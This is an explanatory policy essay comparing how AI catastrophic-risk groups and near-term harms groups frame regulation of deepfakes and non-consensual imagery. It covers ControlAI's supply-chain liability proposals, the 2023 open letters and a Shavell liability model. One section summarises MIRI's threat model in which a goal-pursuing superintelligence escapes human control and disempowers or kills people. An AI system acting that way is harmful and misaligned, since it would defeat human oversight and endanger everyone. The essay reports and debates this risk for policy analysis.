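# How catastrophic-risk advocates and near-term harms advocates frame the regulation of synthetic media and online harms

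## Who are the two camps, and what are they arguing about?

Two groups of campaigners and researchers press governments in liberal democracies to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), but for different reasons. Catastrophic-risk advocates, often called the "AI safety" camp, give priority to preventing mass death, human extinction or the loss of human control. Near-term harms advocates, usually called the "AI ethics" camp, want first to stop and redress harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and sexual abuse imagery.

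Both groups have demands about synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual pictures of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Much of the law on these subjects is online harms regulation, which holds online services, toolmakers or users responsible for illegal or harmful content and conduct online. Two organisations can support the same rule but have different frames, meaning different accounts of what the problem is, who causes it, whom it hurts and how to remedy it.

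### What the organisations want first

Neither camp has formal members, so the practical way to place an organisation is by its main request to lawmakers. ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies in the United Kingdom and the United States, is the clearest example on the catastrophic-risk side. It wants a global ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It declines to support policies that do not address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on AI data centres. By its own count, it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat.

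PauseAI, a volunteer movement that organises protests and lobbies politicians, wants governments to stop developers from building more powerful frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The halt would last until developers know how to build provably safe AI and the systems are under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal, according to PauseAI's *FAQ*, and the group does not regard current models as a threat to human existence.

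The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has a wider remit that includes nuclear war and military AI. In *Our mission*, the institute describes its purpose as steering technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". On the same page, it also acknowledges among its principles that people are suffering harm now, and it counts the concentration of power among the large-scale risks of AI, which fits the stereotype less well.

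The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation on the near-term side that takes no money from corporate donors, also treats concentrated power as a main concern. It campaigns against commercial surveillance, the consolidation of the industry in very few companies and the lack of public accountability. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, works on automated decisions and their effects on rights. In its *Vision, Mission & Values*, it undertakes to expose discriminatory uses of algorithms in public and to campaign for ways of holding someone accountable. The examples in its *Our Approach* come from workplaces, schools, policing and social benefits, and the organisation wants people whom an algorithm has wronged to have access to justice.

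Fake images are closer to the everyday work of a third organisation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its *About* page says its mission is to make the internet safer by holding social media and AI companies responsible for the harms they allow to spread. In evidence to the UK Parliament on the Online Safety Bill, its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, stressed the failures of social media companies and their recommendation algorithms. Near-term harms advocates may therefore come to deepfakes from discrimination law, competition policy or years of argument with social networks, and these starting points lead to different ideas of whom the law should bind.

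### The quarrel of 2023

The division predates the letters that made it famous. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described one set of teams working on privacy and bias, such as a system that gives women lower credit limits than equally qualified men, and another working on "alignment", the problem of getting increasingly powerful systems to do what people want. She added that the two were often working on similar problems. But the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI. Aaronson said that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, and had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

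The public dispute began in late March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually 31,810 of them, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. They also called for measures separate from the pause: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and provenance and watermarking systems, which attach a record of origin or a detectable signal to a file to help people tell real media from synthetic.

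The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the hazards of large language models, to support its opening claim about profound risks. The researchers who wrote the paper, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). On 31 March the group published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They accused the Future of Life Institute of longtermism, a moral outlook that gives great weight to people in the far future, and of neglecting harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft, the concentration of power and "the explosion of synthetic media". They argued that responsibility lies with the companies that build the systems,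 and that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides this by crediting the machine with agency.

On synthetic media, though, the letter and the reply make similar recommendations. The DAIR statement explicitly endorses watermarking, which its authors had already proposed in 2021. They also wanted people always to know when they are looking at synthetic media, and wanted builders to be accountable for what their products put out, which is close to what the pause letter says about liability. The two sides disagreed about the pause and about the reason for acting. The pause letter's signatories saw a race that nobody controlled, while Gebru and her co-authors saw a series of business decisions that regulators could change.

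On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The release also mentions the need to address harms that people already experience, but that line is much less well known than the statement. Critics gave more weight to the executives' signatures, which suggested to them that talk of extinction suited the industry.

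These documents are now dated, since GPT-4 stopped being a frontier model long ago and the laboratories trained its successors without the pause. The suspicion persists, however. In an item published by the AI Now Institute on 30 September 2026, Boyan Milanov, one of its senior scientists, argues that "AI doomerism" has no scientific basis and that companies call for regulation in order to write their own standards.

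### Why two camps are too few

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make the fullest objection to sorting people into these two camps. They reject the stereotype that one side cares only about bias and inequality, thinks the problems are social and regards recent progress as hype, while the other cares only about extinction, thinks the problems are technical and believes the hype.

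Bristow and colleagues find that some of the difference between the camps is real. They think the deepest disagreement may be over whether continued progress is likely to produce AI that humans are wholly unable to control, or whether the chance of that is negligible. A person's answer affects how urgent they find the matter, where they think money should go and which regulation seems proportionate. The two groups also come from different disciplines and have had little to do with each other. But both want robust regulation, both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same proposals.

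The camps' names can mislead. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased police algorithm doesn't threaten the safety of the person it flags. "Ethics" is an odd label for only one camp, because the other camp's longtermism is also a position in moral philosophy. "Near-term" can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness, and it fits discrimination poorly because discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future. Häggström would also drop "long-term", since many researchers now expect the decisive advances in less than ten years. The labels are acceptable only as descriptions of what someone prioritizes.

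Many people care about both catastrophic risks and near-term harms. Hinton has called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, while also saying that these "need to be confronted urgently". The Future of Life Institute funded the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a project at GRAIL, a Purdue University laboratory, according to the laboratory's funder page, *Future of Life Institute*. In October 2023 the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on both present harms and emerging threats, and the institute followed it with broader declarations in 2025 and 2026. Bristow and colleagues cite an open letter calling for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes as an example of the collaboration they would like to see more often.

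There is also a group that opposes most regulation. Häggström calls its position AI accelerationism and names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Their main fear is that safety rules will slow or stop a technology from which humanity stands to gain enormously. With three positions there are three ways to pair two against one, and Häggström finds that people have proposed each of them:

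- In a public debate of June 2023 on whether AI threatens human existence, LeCun shared a side with the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (no relation to the Stochastic Parrots dispute) against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.
- The philosopher Émile Torres puts the safety camp with the accelerationists, on the ground that both descend from the same futurist movements and both would welcome superintelligence once someone had made it safe.
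- Häggström himself, who places his own work mostly on the safety side, regards ethics and safety as natural allies against the accelerationists.

The debate line-up makes sense when the question is whether extinction is a real danger, but Häggström's pairing fits better when the question is whether governments should regulate AI at all, because only the accelerationists object to regulation in principle.

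There may be more than three camps. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes "doomsayers" and "reformers", who roughly match the two camps, and "warriors", who argue from national security and commercial rivalry. Some warriors resist rules, while others ask for them, which the essay attributes to self-interest, since expensive compliance protects companies that are already large. The essay openly sides with the reformers, so its portrait of the doomsayers should be discounted somewhat. Its point about motive is still useful, because supporting regulation does not by itself place anyone in either camp.

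### One fake image and four places to regulate it

Suppose a man wants a nude picture of a colleague and copies an ordinary photograph of her from her social media page. He does not need to know anything about AI. A developer has already trained an image model on a very large collection of pictures and released it. A second business has used that model to build a nudification app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image. The man uploads the photograph, receives the fake and posts it on a platform, where other people see it and copy it.

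Lawmakers can act at four points along this chain. Upstream duties apply before any harmful content exists and bind the developer and the app maker, who build or supply the AI system. Downstream duties apply once someone has made or shared the content, and they bind the platform and the user.

| Point in the chain | Part in the fake image | What lawmakers could require | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
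| Model developer | Trains and releases the image model | Filter the training data, test for sexual images of real people before release, watermark the output | Upstream |
| App maker | Turns the model into a nudification app | Withdraw the tool, or block this use of it | Upstream |
| Platform | Hosts and spreads the picture | Remove it when the victim asks, and keep copies from returning | Downstream |
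| User | Makes the picture and posts it | Answer to a criminal court or pay damages | Downstream |

Each of the four points has an obvious difficulty. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall the copies or stop others from removing the safeguards. An app maker can close one website and open another abroad. If a platform waits for a complaint, the victim's acquaintances may see the picture before it acts. The user may be anonymous. The points can also overlap, since a single company may train a model, offer it in an app and run the network on which people post the results.

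The organisations' demands target different points on this chain, and some fall outside it. The DAIR statement addressed builders. The Center for Countering Digital Hate pursues platforms as well as AI companies. The ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants would apply to developers of systems far more capable than a nudification app requires, and PauseAI's proposal would leave almost every existing model legal. Neither measure would have stopped the man in the example from getting his picture. The 2023 pause letter did call for liability for harm caused by AI, but it did not specify who should bear it, so a legislature could place it at any of the four points.

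## What does each camp think regulation is for?

ControlAI and AlgorithmWatch would both place legal duties on the companies that build powerful AI, but for different purposes. ControlAI wants the law to prevent one particular event. AlgorithmWatch wants it to keep companies and governments answerable to the people their systems affect, for as long as those systems are in use. Their views on evidence, timing and success mostly follow from this difference.

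### A disaster with no court afterwards

Safety law usually improves through accidents. After a bridge falls, investigators find the cause, a court awards damages and engineers build the next bridge differently. The argument from irreversibility starts from the claim that superintelligence would not allow this kind of learning. If humans permanently lost control of such a system, no regulator could tighten the rules afterwards, and in the extreme case no court, defendant or claimant would be left. A duty that applies only after harm would then be worthless, as would a duty that lawmakers adopt only after a first incident has proved the danger.

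The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the subject, sets out the premise in *The Problem* (2025), which *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes at length. MIRI observes that leading companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are economically useful. It thinks that keeping humans around is unlikely to be the most efficient solution to any problem such a system has. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would disempower or kill people, on purpose or as a side effect, and that it "will be able to destroy us". Its remedy is a global "off switch" that would let governments halt development together.

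ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* builds a legislative programme on the same premise. Countries would ban superintelligence and what ControlAI calls its precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking. They would also license advanced AI development and require companies to demonstrate, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The first countries to act would then press the others towards a treaty.

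The requirement to demonstrate safety reverses the usual burden of proof, since a regulator would no longer have to show that a product is dangerous. In *Designing the DIP*, which explains the reasoning behind the plan, ControlAI complains of an "astounding lack of reliability" in even the most basic evaluations of AI systems. If that is right, the developer of a very capable model might have no way to meet the requirement, and licensing would in practice be a ban. ControlAI would presumably accept that result, but legislators who see licensing as the moderate option should be aware of it.

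In the same document, ControlAI explains why it doesn't regard better testing as a solution. It gives the example of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Even if METR's tests worked perfectly and revealed a very dangerous system, the company could ignore the report and carry on, because nothing in a testing plan forbids it. ControlAI concludes that "detection without enforcement is insufficient" and defines success as national bans across the world with an international agreement to enforce them.

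The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a more conditional prohibition, which would bar the development of superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), dated 22 October, also names the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters, and the statement later reached 71,390 signatures. Because public buy-in is a separate condition from safety, even a superintelligence that every scientist believed controllable would stay illegal until the public wanted it. The signatories are therefore also making a claim about who has the right to decide. The one-sentence statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or the buy-in.

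Some catastrophic-risk advocates would accept delaying superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay by six authors, including Thomas Larsen and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on the earlier forecast *AI 2027*. Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. On this view, regulation gives society time to prepare, and the outcome could still count as a success if superintelligence were eventually built.

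The argument from irreversibility depends on the beliefs that loss of control is a real possibility and that it would be permanent. ControlAI supports them mainly with testimony from scientists, world leaders and the heads of AI companies. There may be no better evidence for an event without precedent, but a legislature can't learn from such testimony how probable the event is, or how improbable it would have to become before a worldwide ban would do more harm than good.

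### Rights, power and someone to answer for them

In AlgorithmWatch's most direct reply, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI carries long-term risks but object to making superintelligence the centre of policy. They argue that if everyone assumes superintelligence is coming, the debate shrinks to how to align it with human values, and citizens stop asking which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints.

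Loi and colleagues mainly object to a calculation that they attribute to longtermism. It multiplies a 1% chance of an outcome by the nearly unlimited number of future people the outcome would affect, and the product exceeds the value of anything that affects only the living. Preventing extinction then comes before every other need, and respect for the human rights of people alive today can be treated as comparatively unimportant. Loi and colleagues reject the probabilities because they come from polls of experts and not from observed frequencies, like those of coin flips. They also reject the multiplication because, in their view, dignity is not a quantity and benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of a basic right.

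This criticism fits some longtermist philosophers better than it fits ControlAI. ControlAI warns about the next few years, so most of the people it worries about are already alive, and its argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people. The complaint about expert opinion is also weaker than it sounds, because decision theorists have long used subjective probabilities, and nobody can avoid them when judging something that has never happened. The point about rights still holds, and anyone who makes it would want to know which rights limit the people enforcing a worldwide ban.

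Loi and colleagues describe an alternative that is "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led". AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments, structured reviews of how a system may affect people's rights, with input from a range of people. It studied large language models during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards against election misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. It also investigates data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. Most of this work concerns an imbalance of power in a particular place, and making the product safer would not satisfy the organisation if that imbalance remained.

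Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, had developed that last point two years earlier in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). The piece responded to a week in which the White House issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and the United Kingdom announced an AI Safety Institute. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had proposed treating threats to humanity and threats to individuals as one "full spectrum" of risk. Chen thought this was clever politics but a trap for people who care about present harms, because once every harm is a safety problem, the natural remedies are standards, audits and reporting requirements. Activists can then ask whether a company ran its surveillance system carefully, but they have lost the language for asking whether it should collect the data at all, or how the system affects workers' bargaining power.

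Chen's evidence is a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence" by white mobs. According to Murakawa, that definition made violence seem legitimate if it followed the correct procedure. Reformers modernised the police, and prisons grew. Chen offers this as a warning, and an analogy cannot show that audits have crowded out other remedies for AI. It does identify something a safety test can miss. In the example of the man who wants a nude picture of his colleague, a tester could check whether the image model produces such pictures without asking whether the developer was entitled to train it on other people's photographs.

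Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares what "safety" means in two official texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats a system as safe if it avoids harms such as discrimination in normal use. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang asks "safety for whom?" and finds the same question in Kamala Harris's remarks at the 2023 summit in Britain. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

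### The five points side by side

| | ControlAI | Future of Life Institute, in its Statement | Loi and colleagues, for AlgorithmWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to avoid | Human extinction or loss of control over the future | Extinction, economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, dignity and control | Violated rights, discrimination and unaccountable power, with long-term risks also in view |
| Evidence needed before acting | Expert warnings justify a ban; developers must then prove a system safe to run | Expert concern justifies a ban; lifting it takes scientific consensus | Documented effects on people, plus structured assessment of likely ones |
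| Who bears the duty | Developers of superintelligence and its precursors; states, through a treaty | Anyone developing superintelligence | Companies and governments that build or use AI |
| When the duty applies | Before development, and again before a system runs | Before development | Before use, through impact assessments, and after harm |
| What counts as success | An enforced worldwide ban | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent | Institutions that protect rights and hold AI's owners to account |

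The rows on who bears the duty and when it applies differ less than the stereotype suggests. All three columns put duties on developers, and an impact assessment comes before the harm, so both camps want some prevention. The rows on evidence and success differ more. If a law removed half of the discriminatory systems in use, AlgorithmWatch could reasonably count it as half a success. A treaty that half of the leading AI powers signed might achieve nothing by ControlAI's standard, because a single developer outside it could still build what it prohibits. This is probably one reason ControlAI finds partial measures so unattractive.

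Deepfakes are missing from ControlAI's column, although the organisation lists policy on them among its past work in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm. Work on bias, loss of privacy and AI-assisted terrorism would all qualify, so they would object to separating the two camps' concerns. They think researchers should judge each project on its merits. Their examples show that the same methods can address both kinds of harm. Researchers search training data for hateful material and for information with dangerous uses, and can filter out both. Testers check the same language model for hate speech and for instructions to make dangerous chemicals.

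There is a good case against dividing the research field, but it doesn't follow that one kind of law suits every harm. A court can hear a discrimination claim next year and correct its approach the year after. The dispute is over whether anyone could make a similar correction after losing control of a superintelligence.

### What each side can answer

ControlAI has a good reply to the charge that concern about catastrophe is a project of rich and unaccountable people, because it makes the same charge itself. In *Designing the DIP*, it accuses Open Philanthropy of placing trusted people in AI companies and governments while leaving the public uninformed. Open Philanthropy is the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through evidence and calculation. Loi and colleagues criticise the same organisation for its influence over policymakers. The two texts are close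 on democratic process, since ControlAI's plan is to tell lawmakers and citizens openly about the danger and ask them to take a position.

Its more important reply is that AlgorithmWatch's methods work well when harm is visible and repeated, because investigators can document a case, name the company responsible and get it to change its behaviour. They work badly if the first clear case does so much damage that there is no later chance to correct the problem. The Statement also takes rights seriously, listing the loss of civil liberties and dignity among its reasons for a prohibition.

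In their best reply, near-term harms advocates agree that survival matters but dispute how to secure it. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and societies that can't coordinate can't deal with existential threats. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, and that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. This argument should trouble ControlAI, which wants parliaments to pass bans and governments to honour a treaty, because both depend on the kind of institution that AlgorithmWatch is trying to protect.

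The paper concedes that its argument needs empirical research. Nobody has measured how much an anti-discrimination rule adds to a country's ability to keep an arms-control treaty, and the effect could be very small. Strengthening institutions is also slow, so it suits a danger several decades away much better than one that ControlAI expects within a few years.

### How far to trust the manifestos

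Much of this contrast rests on documents written to stir readers. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev studied three such texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, DAIR's 2022 *Research Philosophy* and Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which represents the accelerationists. They examined each text's vision of the future, its view of the social order and its values, the role it gives science and technology, and how much control it gives humans over what happens.

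The texts differ widely on the first three dimensions. MIRI wants humanity to survive and sees everyone as a potential loser, including those who briefly control the technology. Andreessen wants growth and treats the people who build things as heroes. DAIR wants research to be accountable to marginalised communities and to pay the community members who take part. Only DAIR treats refusing to build a harmful system as worthwhile in itself.

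Oldenburg and Papyshev find that the texts are unexpectedly alike on the fourth dimension. Each presents a future of extinction, stagnation or deepening inequality as nearly fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism and think it narrows the choices that governments consider. They prefer "pragmatic" governance, in which officials record what AI systems actually do, run pilot schemes, revise rules based on the results, and give people who are harmed better ways to complain and obtain redress.

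"Determinism" seems too strong a word for what they found. Predicting a disaster unless governments act implies that governments can prevent it, and almost any call for a new law has that form. Their own proposal also faces the problem of irreversibility. They compare AI with nuclear power, whose regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but acknowledge that MIRI's scenario allows no second chance. They suggest that because most AI failures today are observable and repeated, society could improve its oversight before AI reaches the dangerous threshold. They leave open whether the comparison holds.

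The study has limits, most of which are stated in the paper. It uses one text to represent each group, compares them at a single point in time, and does not try to show how the ideas reach policymakers. DAIR's document is about how to conduct research, while MIRI's is about a threat and what governments should do, so part of the difference comes from genre. A manifesto is a fair guide to what an organisation wants people to believe, but a poor guide to what it would accept in negotiations over a bill.

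### A test from the economics of accidents

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied accidents and took no part in this debate, so his theory is a useful check on it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, compares two ways of making people careful. Liability leaves people free to act but makes them pay for the damage they cause, while safety regulation sets requirements in advance. Which works better depends on four things: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

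His *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which also appeared in a journal the following year, expresses the second and third of these in mathematical form. Let x be what a developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm if the accident happens. Society's total expected cost is x + p(x)H. The developer has assets A and a chance q of being held liable. Since nobody can collect more than A, the developer looks for the lowest value of x + p(x) × q × min(H, A), where min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. The share of the harm that the developer expects to pay, if the accident happens, is therefore:

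**q × min(H, A) / H**

At 100%, liability alone leads to the right amount of care in the model. Below that, the developer spends too little. Here are two invented cases, offered purely as an illustration:

| | Harm (H) | Assets (A) | Chance of liability (q) | Share expected to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a very capable model causes a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $50 billion | 1 | 1 × 50 billion / 1 trillion = 5% |
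| Deepfake app injures one victim | $50,000 | Sufficient | 0.02 | 0.02 × 50,000 / 50,000 = 2% |

Both shares, 5% and 2%, are far below those in Shavell's numerical example, in which harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. When he gave the parties $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of facing a suit, they expected to pay between about 46% and 65% of the harm, and liability still did better than a uniform safety standard. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, they expected to pay between 30% and 50%, and the standard did better. The point at which the standard overtakes liability depends on the accident probabilities he assumed, so it isn't a general threshold. But both shares are so far below it that, on this reasoning, rules that apply before harm occurs would be the better choice in both invented cases.

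The possible remedies differ because the developer in the trillion-dollar case would certainly be held liable but could not pay, whereas the app maker has the money but is almost never held liable. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), a later reference entry, gives multiplying damages by 1/q as a remedy for the second problem. One deepfake victim in fifty wins a case, so q is 1/50 and each winner would receive fifty times the harm, or $2.5 million. The app maker's expected payment would then return to $50,000 per victim. Multiplying damages does nothing in the trillion-dollar case, because the developer would already lose everything it owns. It can also fail in the deepfake case, because if the app had 1,000 victims, 20 of them would win a total of $50 million, which a small company could not pay either.

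After an extinction there would be no court and no claimants, so q would be zero and so would the share, whatever the developer owns. This is the argument from irreversibility in Shavell's terms. It is weakened somewhat by the model's assumption that injurers and victims are different people. An AI company's executives would die in an extinction too, so they have a reason to take care even without the threat of a lawsuit. ControlAI evidently does not think that reason is enough, since it says the companies' chief executives warn of extinction while their companies race ahead.

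The model also shows when rules are hard to set. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is and must set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. That matters little when the danger is obvious, as in his example of driving fast in a school zone. A nudification app is about as easy to judge, because the harm is its purpose. With superintelligence, experts dispute both the size of p(x) and whether any feasible amount of care would reduce it. Someone who thinks that no precaution would work has to ask for a ban on the activity, as ControlAI does.

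Shavell's 2008 entry also clarifies Chen's complaint by separating the level of care from the level of activity. A negligence rule, which punishes carelessness, leads people to act carefully but also to do too much of the risky activity, since they don't pay for accidents that happen despite their care. An audit regime could have the same weakness if every company ran its surveillance to a high standard but the total amount of surveillance still grew. ControlAI and Chen are both trying to restrict an activity, though not the same one.

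For deepfakes, whether a regulator would help depends largely on why q is so low. Victims may not sue because a case costs too much. Shavell (2008) reports estimates that administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A regulator with its own budget could help with that. But if q is low because the app maker is anonymous or abroad, the regulator will have as much trouble finding it as the victim had. Lawmakers would then need to impose duties on someone the regulator can reach. Shavell lists vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the wrongdoer answer for the harm, as one response to defendants who cannot pay. Lawmakers might also apply it to an app store or hosting company that deals with a defendant nobody can find.

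Both cases use invented numbers, and nobody has the data to estimate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. The formula also omits administrative costs, as Shavell notes of his model. The most serious simplification is using $50,000 to represent a woman's humiliation and the violation of her rights. In the model, an app maker that paid that sum for every fake would have exactly the right incentives, and it could stay in business if the app earned more than it paid out. On the view of rights that Loi and colleagues defend, the law should forbid the app even then.

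## How do catastrophic-risk advocates frame deepfakes?

ControlAI asked parliaments to ban deepfakes before it asked them to ban superintelligence. Its deepfake campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024, according to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*. During that time it wrote a policy paper and draft bills for the United Kingdom and the United States. It argued almost entirely from harms that people already suffer and hardly mentioned extinction.

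### Why every link in the chain should be liable

In a short statement of 31 January, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), ControlAI defined deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos that are made without consent and that "a reasonable person would mistake as real". It meant this to exclude satire, memes and parody, but the definition would also exclude a nude image with "made with AI" printed across it, because the image would deceive nobody. Yet Miotti and Wasil (2024) argue in the campaign's policy paper, *Combatting deepfakes*, that a labelled sexual fake still distresses and objectifies the woman it shows. ControlAI's campaign policy page covers such images because it instead defines deepfakes by their purpose, which is to produce sexual imagery, commit fraud or spread misinformation.

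Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who both worked at ControlAI, argue that governments must make deepfakes hard to produce as well as illegal. Making a deepfake takes no knowledge of AI, and some apps finish one in under 30 seconds, so there are billions of potential creators. Many victims never find out that a fake exists, the police may never identify who made it, and nobody can recall software that users have already downloaded. But only a few companies train powerful image models, and a few others rent out computing power on a large scale. Miotti and Wasil would require every party in the deepfake supply chain to show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes.

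| Party | What Miotti and Wasil would require | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creators and sharers | Not to make or spread deepfakes | Criminal punishment, and damages if the victim sues |
| Model developers | Stop the model from producing sexual or fraudulent fakes, show that users cannot easily get round the safeguards, and keep illegal material out of the training data | Liability for negligence |
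| Model providers, which offer a model to users | Verify accounts, look for attempts to make deepfakes and cut off malicious users | Liability for negligence |
| Compute providers, which rent out computing power | Monitor how customers use it and withdraw it from those who misuse it | Liability for negligence |

The January statement combines the last two rows under "AI deployers". The model for deployers is banking, where institutions must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions to prevent money laundering. For developers, Miotti and Wasil point to satellite navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds to prevent their use in weapons.

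They chose negligence as the standard because they thought a test of intent would be too easy to evade. A UK bill at the time would have punished people who made equipment intending to enable intimate image abuse. A toolmaker could answer that it only meant to help people alter pictures with consent, even if most of its users altered them without it. Under a negligence rule, liability would depend on what the toolmaker did to prevent the abuse.

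In the example, the man who wants a nude picture of his colleague would commit a crime by making the image, even if he never posted it. The app maker, the developer of the underlying model and the cloud company whose machines ran the app would all have to show what they had done to stop him. Including the cloud company is probably the most useful addition, because even an app maker that nobody can trace probably rents its computing power from a company that a regulator can find.

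The proposal is weaker against software that people already have. Miotti and Wasil say that malicious users would have access to deepfake technology only through an application programming interface (API), a connection to a model that stays on the provider's computers. But someone who has already saved an open-weight model and owns a good graphics card could run it without an API, as Miotti and Wasil's own remark about downloaded software implies. The rule would also make it difficult to release a new open-weight image model lawfully.

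The paper applies the proposal to three recent events. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged them not to vote in the primary. More than 100 deepfake advertisements impersonating Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promoted an investment scam and may have reached 400,000 people. At a New Jersey high school, male students made sexual deepfakes of more than 30 female classmates. Miotti and Wasil argue that upstream duties would have helped in all three cases because companies would have had a reason to act before anyone identified a culprit. They do not establish which tool produced each fake, so it is unclear whether the duties would have applied to the companies behind those tools.

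Miotti and Wasil also answer two objections. They argue that a ban can respect the free speech protections of the US First Amendment, because copyright and defamation law already restrict some speech while making exceptions for parody and comment. They also argue against relying on watermarks, because research they cite from Harvard indicates that a determined attacker can remove them, and because a label does not undo sexual humiliation. The 2023 pause letter and DAIR's reply to it, by contrast, both recommended watermarking.

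By its own count, ControlAI won the public support of 64 UK legislators, including members of the Scottish Parliament and the Northern Ireland Assembly. Signatories of its *Campaign Statement* include the Conservative Caroline Nokes and Labour's John McDonnell. They call for liability for both producing and disseminating deepfakes. The statement does not mention extinction or superintelligence, so signing it does not indicate a legislator's view of either. ControlAI also lists a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament among its achievements, but no enacted law. It reports a poll in which 86% of UK respondents favoured a ban on deepfakes, though a respondent could easily favour a ban without having an opinion on whether cloud companies should monitor their customers.

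### Where the growth figures come from

ControlAI repeatedly claims that deepfake sexual content grew by over 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023. Neither figure is a reliable measure of the whole problem.

The fraud figure comes from Onfido (2023), a company that sells online identity checks. It reported 31 times as many deepfakes as a year earlier, a rise of 3,000%, based on the checks it ran for clients between September 2022 and September 2023. The figure covers only attempts to get past one company's identity checks, so it is weak evidence about scams like the Sunak advertisements. Onfido's announcement also gives no starting number, and a 31-fold rise from a very small base may still leave a small total. Sumsub, which like Onfido sells protection against the threat it measured, reported a tenfold increase from 2022 to 2023, according to ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency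 Industry is Targeted Most in Deepfake Frauds* (2024).

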